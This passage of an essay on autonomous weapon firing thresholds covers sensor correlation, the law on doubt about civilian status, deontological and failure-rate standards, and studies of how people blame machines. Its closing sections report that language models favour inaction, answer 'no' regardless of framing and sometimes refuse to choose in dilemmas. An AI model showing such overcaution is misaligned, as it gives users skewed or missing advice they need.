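Real sensors rarely have the independence that the figures of 88% and 99% depend on, because one cause can affect all of them. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood mentions sandstorms, glare from snow that hinders optical sensors, and thick foliage that masks heat. Three pictures taken through the same dust can all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sensors.

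Suppose that one civilian truck in 100 carries something, such as long tools under a blanket, that looks like weapons to every sensor. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the other errors are independent. The probability that a truck carries fighters is then 61% after two flags, instead of 88%, and 63% after three, instead of 99%. Of the 1,000 trucks on the road, about ten are civilian trucks with such a load and 20 carry fighters, and looking again with the same sensors does little to tell them apart. If k is 10, this drone should never fire, however many flags it collects.

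More observation can also increase confidence without adding evidence. On 21 September 2015, airstrikes by the American-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. The legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque examines the strikes in *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, published by Just Security. Drones had watched the houses for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening the gate for vehicles. In its report, the coalition took this as a sign that Islamic State was controlling access, and said the lack of visible weapons was not unusual, because the group hid them.

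Haque answers that evidence equally consistent with military and civilian use brings an attacker no closer to verifying the target. The arithmetic supports him. The classifier flags fighters' trucks 19 times as often as civilians' trucks, so a flag multiplies the odds that a truck belongs to fighters by 19. But if men open gates about as often at family homes as at military ones, seeing them do it barely changes the odds that a home is military.

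### What another look costs

In Mosul, waiting would apparently have carried little risk. Haque found nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that its forces were in danger, that fighters were about to escape or that the drones were needed elsewhere. Waiting is riskier with the truck, because it is getting closer to the village.

Suppose two independent sensors have flagged the truck, so the probability is 88%, and a third could check it. Whether the drone should wait depends on k:

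- If k is 1, the third check is useless. Even if the sensor doesn't flag the truck, the probability falls only to 28%, which is still above the 17% threshold.
- If k is 100, the drone should hold fire at 88% anyway, so it loses nothing by looking again.
- If k is 10, firing now has an expected cost of 4.8, again measured in deaths allowed. Another check reduces this to 1.1 if the truck stays within reach, but the cost is 17.6 if the drone loses its chance to fire. Waiting is better as long as the risk of losing that chance is below about 22%.

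A designer could therefore give the drone a rule for when to stop looking as well as a threshold for firing. The rule would need an estimate of how soon the truck will be out of reach, which may be easier to get than a reliable estimate of who is inside.

### How much doubt the law tolerates

With k = 1, the drone may fire even when the passengers are almost five times as likely to be civilians as fighters. This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, although the article does not define how much doubt triggers the presumption.

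Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the delegates who drafted the Protocol left the question unsettled. They rejected a proposal from Belgium and the United Kingdom to keep the presumption until there were "reasonable grounds" to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. States have since adopted different standards. As Haque notes, the Netherlands gives people the benefit of "any uncertainty", while France and the United Kingdom apply the presumption only when "substantial doubt" remains. France and the United Kingdom also hold that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. That exception would not obviously help the villagers, since they are not his troops.

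The ICRC's guidance on direct participation lets the required certainty vary with the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Wrongly holding fire is also a wrong decision, so the villagers' deaths seem to count as part of that harm. Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) quotes one state's manual that goes further, under which doubt is weighed against "the consequences of not attacking". This is close to the formula, where n stands for those consequences.

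*American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (The Intercept, 2015) reports that the Defense Department's 2015 manual rejected a legal presumption of civilian status because it might "demand a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". But according to the Lieber Institute article, the latest manual makes that presumption a commander's starting point. American policy has sometimes been stricter than the department's view of the law. In 2013, the government required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

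Schmitt and Schauss propose that an attack on an uncertain target is lawful if the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. This inequality gives no extra weight to killing. If the desired effect is saving 20 villagers, the unintended harm is killing four civilians, and every life has the same value, it becomes the formula with k = 1, and the threshold is again 17%. Schmitt and Schauss would resist this calculation, because they offer the inequality as a way to think about targeting and warn against applying it mechanically. They are also thinking more of military value than of rescued villagers.

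### Haque's more demanding standard

Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that balancing of this kind ignores the moral asymmetry between killing and letting die, and so would sometimes permit soldiers to deliberately kill people who are probably civilians. In his view, soldiers must at a minimum reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before they attack. How much more certainty they need depends on how much harm each kind of error would do and on that moral asymmetry.

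Schmitt and Schauss describe how he applies this to three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they are about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident". If they are about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough.

The truck falls into the last group, since four fighters threaten 20 villagers. One flag would not justify a reasonable belief that the passengers are fighters, because they are still more likely to be civilians. Two independent flags probably would, since Haque's later Just Security article describes the minimum as a "clear preponderance of reliable evidence", and 88% seems to meet this if the sensors are independent.

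Whatever the value of k, a large enough village will bring the formula's threshold below 50%. If k is 10 and the fighters threaten 200 villagers instead of 20, the threshold drops from 67% to 17%. Haque's minimum also prevents this, because it requires the drone to hold fire if the passengers are probably civilians. This limit is attractive when 200 lives are at stake, because the people in the truck can object to being killed on a suspicion that is probably false. It is harder to accept if 20,000 people may die.

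Haque also requires soldiers to take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and to hold their fire if they cannot or will not. For a drone, this would normally mean flying low enough for a better view even if someone might shoot it down.

Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings non-legal ideas into the law. This is a reasonable criticism of his account of what the law already requires. It matters less to an engineer, who has to choose one certainty threshold from the wide range the law seems to allow and needs some moral reason for the choice.

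Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum but sets it at a preponderance of the evidence, so the person must be more likely than not to be a lawful target. She argues that giving extra weight to killing above this level counts the same consideration twice. On her standard, the drone could fire when the probability is over 50%, whereas a designer who sets k at 10 would wait for 67%.

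The charge of double-counting is less persuasive if the designer uses whichever threshold is higher, because the two are never added together. With 20 villagers and k = 10, the higher threshold is the formula's 67%, and with 200 villagers it is the minimum.

### Whether a right can have a weight

Some philosophers would reject the formula. They would say that if the family in the truck has a right not to be killed, it is a mistake to give that right a number and trade it against other people's lives. Moral theories built on such rights and prohibitions are usually called deontological, and in their absolute form, no amount of good can justify breaking a prohibition.

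Huemer (2010) explains in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that uncertainty creates a problem for absolute prohibitions. If a ban on deliberately killing innocent people applies whenever there is any chance that the target is innocent, a drone can never fire. If it applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never protects anyone. The remaining option is to set a threshold for the risk, but thresholds give odd results when actions are combined. For example, a rule that forbids any course of action with more than a 5% chance of killing civilians would permit each of two strikes with independent 4% risks, but forbid carrying out both, because the combined risk is about 7.8%.

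Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers the further complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary by deriving one without giving the prohibition a finite weight. In the truck case, he would reason roughly that killing a family is worse than any other result, and respecting their right by holding fire is better than any other. If the passengers are at least as likely to be civilians as fighters, holding fire has at least a 50% chance of the best result and no chance of the worst, while firing has at least a 50% chance of the worst and no chance of the best. However good a result we choose as the standard, holding fire is at least as likely as firing to meet it, so the drone should hold fire.

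This gives a threshold of 50% in the simplest cases, whatever the size of the village. But Tarsney assumes that the safe option is certainly permissible. If the operator has a duty to protect the villagers, holding fire may be wrong too, and the result doesn't follow so easily.

Defenders of the formula can correctly reply that any fixed threshold implies a weight. In the truck case, a designer who chooses 50% for Tarsney's reasons makes the same choices as someone who sets k at 5. But the implied weight depends on how many villagers are in danger. With 2,000, the same threshold would imply a k of 500, so no single weight explains the designer's choices. The implied number is still useful, because the villagers can use it to see how many of their lives the designer would risk to avoid killing one person in the truck, and they can ask for a justification.

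Lazar (2018) argues in *In dubious battle* that a fixed standard for killing, like the "beyond a reasonable doubt" of criminal trials, faces insurmountable obstacles, and that deontologists should stop resisting decision theory. He thinks fitting deontology into it is more promising than deontology's supporters or critics assumed. Tarsney thinks Lazar's approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. For a weapon designer, both sides end up with a probability at which the drone may fire, and they differ only over whether that probability should fall as the village gets larger.

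### Judging a weapon by its failure rate

A certainty threshold applies to each shot, whereas Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, suggest judging autonomous weapons by how often they fail over many uses, as engineers judge other products. An engineer builds a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. If a flood expected only once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

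Some products can be judged only by their results over many uses. If no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller treat weapons the same way, and mention a possible limit of one non-combatant killed for every 100 combatants attacked. They hold that such a killing could infringe the non-combatant's right not to be killed without anyone being blameworthy, much as it may be permissible to turn a runaway tram onto one person.

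They set two conditions, and the stricter one applies. The weapon must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects villagers in a valley from floods. The dam could collapse, but the villagers benefit if their total risk of drowning falls.

Simpson and Müller also care about who bears the risk. They imagine a population of 20 million in which each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. They find the second policy objectionable because it protects most people at the expense of a few. A drone that made the village safer by making the road more dangerous for farmers would face the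 same objection.

Their conditions measure the risk that military operations create and leave out the villagers who die because a weapon holds fire, so a drone that never fired would easily meet the conditions. Regulators who adopted this approach would need to set a second limit, on missed engagements, and the balance between the two limits would again depend on k.

A failure rate is meaningful only for a particular task, because an average across tasks can also hide bad decisions. Suppose a drone attacks 1,000 tanks without error and then attacks 14 trucks, each because of a single flag. About ten of the trucks would carry civilians, yet only about 1% of the drone's attacks would have been mistakes.

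Wood argues that people should ask how reliable a weapon is for a given task, in a given place, in the hands of a given user. A rifle, for example, has no single rate of jamming. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often for a trained marine who keeps the sand out than for a novice. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source may work as designed and still hit a civilian transmitter, and Wood blames the user who launches it where military and civilian transmitters are both present.

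A 95% threshold for the drone is therefore reliable only in conditions like those in which engineers tested the classifier. If dust or a change in traffic makes the software output 96% when the true figure is 60%, raising the threshold to 97% may not help, because an output of 97% could be just as wrong. Having the drone hold fire whenever conditions differ too much from those in its tests would be safer. Wood relies on competent crews to notice such changes and respond to them, but once jamming has cut the link, the crew can do this only through the limits they set before launch.

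## How people judge machines that strike and machines that hold fire

Whoever sets a weapon's firing threshold may have to defend the results to the public, and people do not always judge firing and holding fire by the same standard. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In a 1991 paper, the psychologists Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. Many participants thought worse of the player if he recommended the dressing than if he said nothing while his opponent ordered it, although he hoped to make his opponent ill in both cases.

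Calling this tendency a "bias" implies that it is a mistake, which people who see a moral difference between killing and letting die would dispute. It is also unclear how far the tendency extends to soldiers, whose job includes firing, or to machines.

### A strike that would endanger a child

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile would kill terrorists who are about to carry out a suicide bombing, and the military and legal commanders have approved the launch. But a child has entered the blast zone. Each participant read about a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. Participants then said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame it deserved from 0 to 100, and explained their answers.

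The researchers recruited 720 participants for the first study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 35 cents each. The second study had 549 participants and used the AI as its only machine, while the third had 556 and used the drone.

Participants in the second and third studies also said what the agent should do before learning what it did. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should. This is far more support than Danielson and colleagues found for firing on a weapons maker beside an innocent farmer (24.2%), but the stories differ. In these two studies, an attack is imminent, the child might survive, and commanders have approved the strike.

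Participants wanted the same thing from people and machines, but they judged their decisions differently. In the first study, 26% called it wrong for the pilot to cancel and 15% called it wrong for him to launch. For the machines, 20% called it wrong to cancel and 28% called it wrong to launch.

Blame followed a similar pattern. Participants generally blamed cancelling more than launching, since most of them wanted the strike. After allowing for this, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. The gap between pilot and machine was therefore about 14 points, and it was about 19 points in the second study.

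Malle and colleagues explain this by the chain of command. A pilot who launches carries out a decision his superiors have approved, which gives him an excuse if the child dies. If he cancels, he defies them. Participants may have pictured the machines as more independent, so that the commanders' approval did less to excuse a launch and counted less against a cancellation.

The third study tested this explanation by changing how independent each agent seemed. When the researchers used the word "autonomous" only at the drone's first mention, the difference between the drone and the pilot shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In another version, the pilot checked with his commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the authorised pilot received only 8.5 points more.

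Both results fit the explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. The difference between the two pilots narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). For the drone, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, but one may still have existed. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) later gave a broader explanation: people can imagine what a human went through in making such a decision, so they grant the human justifications that they do not grant a machine.

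If the chain of command does explain the difference, an army could change how much people blame its drone by describing the drone as part of a unit under orders, without changing how it behaves.

### Participants who would not judge a machine

Many participants in the first study denied that the machine could be a moral agent, with comments such as "it's a machine". The researchers excluded these participants from the analysis, which removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. The published version, *AI in the Sky* (2019), reports in its abstract that 72% of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally and 51% were comfortable judging the drone, so in both versions about half would not judge the drone.

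These participants may well have been right, since present weapons do not appear to meet the usual conditions for moral agency. Malle and colleagues argue that excluding them did not affect the comparison, because most of them gave the machine little or no blame. However, the participants wrote their comments after learning what the machine had done. If a launch made people more likely than a cancellation did to say "it's only a machine", the exclusions could have changed the comparison.

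The effects were also small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation or less, and all three studies used one story. Participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes online, and the researchers gave the pilot more say than he would have in a real chain of command.

### A runaway train in a mine

An earlier experiment produced a very different pattern. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about a mine train, carrying four miners, that is about to hit a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to.

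*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an early version of Scheutz and Malle's 2021 chapter, reports detailed figures from that study and from a new version of it with 199 participants. The table shows the share of participants who called each decision wrong.

| Story | Agent | Wrong to act | Wrong to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike, first study | Pilot | 15% | 26% |
| Missile strike, first study | Drone or AI | 28% | 20% |
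| Mine train, 2015 | Repairman | 49% | 15% |
| Mine train, 2015 | Robot | 13% | 30% |
| Mine train, new version | Either | 36% | 16% |

In the missile story, more people condemned the machines for launching than for cancelling, but in the 2015 mine story, more condemned the robot for doing nothing than for acting. The chain of command could explain why the results differ for the two humans, but it doesn't explain why they also differ for the machines. The pilot defies his superiors if he cancels, while nobody has told the repairman to do anything.

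Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the 2015 pattern again in three more studies, with robots receiving more blame for inaction and humans for action. But the difference between human and robot disappeared in the new version of the mine story, which made it clearer that hitting the lone miner was the means of slowing the train and used more language about saving lives. They could not tell which change mattered.

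The largest recent test also failed to find a difference. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults. The share who thought it permissible to divert the train was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people said the robot should divert it than said the repairman should (78.7% against 73.1%), but the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not measure blame, so it did not test that part of the earlier findings.

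Mentioning the robot's designers had a clearer effect. Only 61.8% thought it permissible for the robot to divert the train when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed it. Asked whether the engineers should program the robot to do so, 65.3% said yes. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers have time to reflect.

Participants became less willing to sacrifice one person to save four once they thought about the designers. This shift is the opposite of what follows from the claim that killing and letting die are equivalent for a designer, who should therefore minimise deaths. An army that defends a drone's rules by counting the lives they save may therefore persuade fewer people than it expects.

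### Cadets and their advisers

Machines can also influence decisions about force by giving advice. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), researchers had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

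After each cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this story meant killing more civilians. The cadet chose again, and the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice.

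Cadets followed the robot's advice about as often as the person's, even though several said they did not trust the robot. One wrote that it was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Few cadets in either group said they were simply following the adviser, and most gave their own reasons, such as the number of deaths or a soldier's duty to protect civilians.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because the researchers kept asking. Every cadet also received the recommendations in the same order. The return to protecting civilians may therefore reflect the cadets' own values as much as the second recommendation. Still, if a single recommendation did lead about half the cadets to change their answers, a consistent slant in an adviser's recommendations could matter a great deal.

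### Language models that prefer inaction

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may be biased toward inaction. In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), several models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

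A study with 474 more people replicated this result and found another bias. Unlike the human participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should the drone fire?" and to "Should the drone hold fire?" The researchers found both biases again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

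The biases probably come from fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a basic model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases. The version without fine-tuning showed neither, nor did a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Developers who reward a chatbot for seeming careful may therefore teach it to prefer doing nothing, though a military model with different training could be biased toward acting.

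In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a deer is badly injured and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

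| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | Under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones in all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared. Llama 3.1's rate was 49% in the small version and 11% in the large one. But a model with little omission bias can instead be too ready to intervene, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was.

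These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues selected hard cases, where a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to follow five different moral theories. On a random sample from the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 8%. None of the 13 models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those.

The wording of a prompt also affects models' answers, so each percentage describes a model under one set of instructions. When Lee and colleagues told eight of the models to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. When they told the models to imagine the reverse version of each dilemma before answering, omission bias rose to 57%. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from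 "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

### A biased adviser on the use of force

A preference for inaction is an unreliable safeguard in a military adviser because it favours whatever is already under way, which may be an attack. Suppose an officer has the same doubtful evidence about the truck on two different days. On the first, nobody has ordered a strike, and she asks a language model whether to order one. The model answers "no", and the truck drives on. On the second, a drone is already approaching the truck, and she asks whether to call it off. The model again answers "no", and the drone attacks. The bias could contribute to a missed engagement on the first day and a false engagement on the second.

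A model that declines to advise can have the same effect. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to choose in a dilemma, and the researchers had to ask again. An officer with a drone on its final approach may not have time to repeat the question.

Nobody has measured how often this would happen in military use. Lee and colleagues deliberately avoided stories in which the agent's superior had set events in motion, because a model might then answer "no" in deference to the superior. In the military, superiors often do set events in motion, so a model might be even more reluctant to recommend stopping a strike that a general had ordered. Cheung and colleagues did not test how the advice affects users, so it is also unclear how far officers would follow it.

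An officer could check the model for bias by asking about the strike in both forms, in separate conversations, and giving its advice no weight if the two answers conflict. This takes a little time, but it can reveal a bias she would miss if she saw only one confident answer.

### What opinions can show about right and wrong

Surveys like these show what people believe, but Chen and Xie accept that such data "cannot establish moral truths". If 83% of participants want the missile launched, it does not follow that the pilot is morally permitted to kill the child, who has as strong a claim to life as anyone who could have been surveyed.

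The results are more useful for predicting how people will behave. A pilot who expects more blame for cancelling than for launching has a reason to launch even if he doubts he should. The peacekeepers who feared prosecution for using too much force had the opposite incentive. Anyone designing a constraint or an inquiry into its failures should know which incentive applies.

Experiments can also show that an intuition is unreliable. In the new version of the mine story, 14% of participants who judged the repairman first called his inaction wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Philosophers who rely on people's reactions to such cases have some reason to check whether those reactions depend on the order in which the cases are presented.

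A model could be consistent and still have poor judgement, for example if it recommended killing the child every time. An apparent inconsistency is not always a mistake, but Lee and colleagues give an example that is hard to defend. They describe a model that advises against arranging an operation if it is not yet scheduled, and against cancelling it if it is, even though the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases.

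But suppose the farmer and his children are beside the truck, and an operator asks whether to fire. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may answer "no", because firing would kill the family. If another unit's missile is already on its way and the operator asks whether to divert it, the same person may again answer "no", because diverting it would remove protection that the other unit has given the village. The two answers lead to opposite outcomes and would count as omission bias in Lee and colleagues' test, yet both follow from the same principle. Counting answers cannot show whether that principle is correct.
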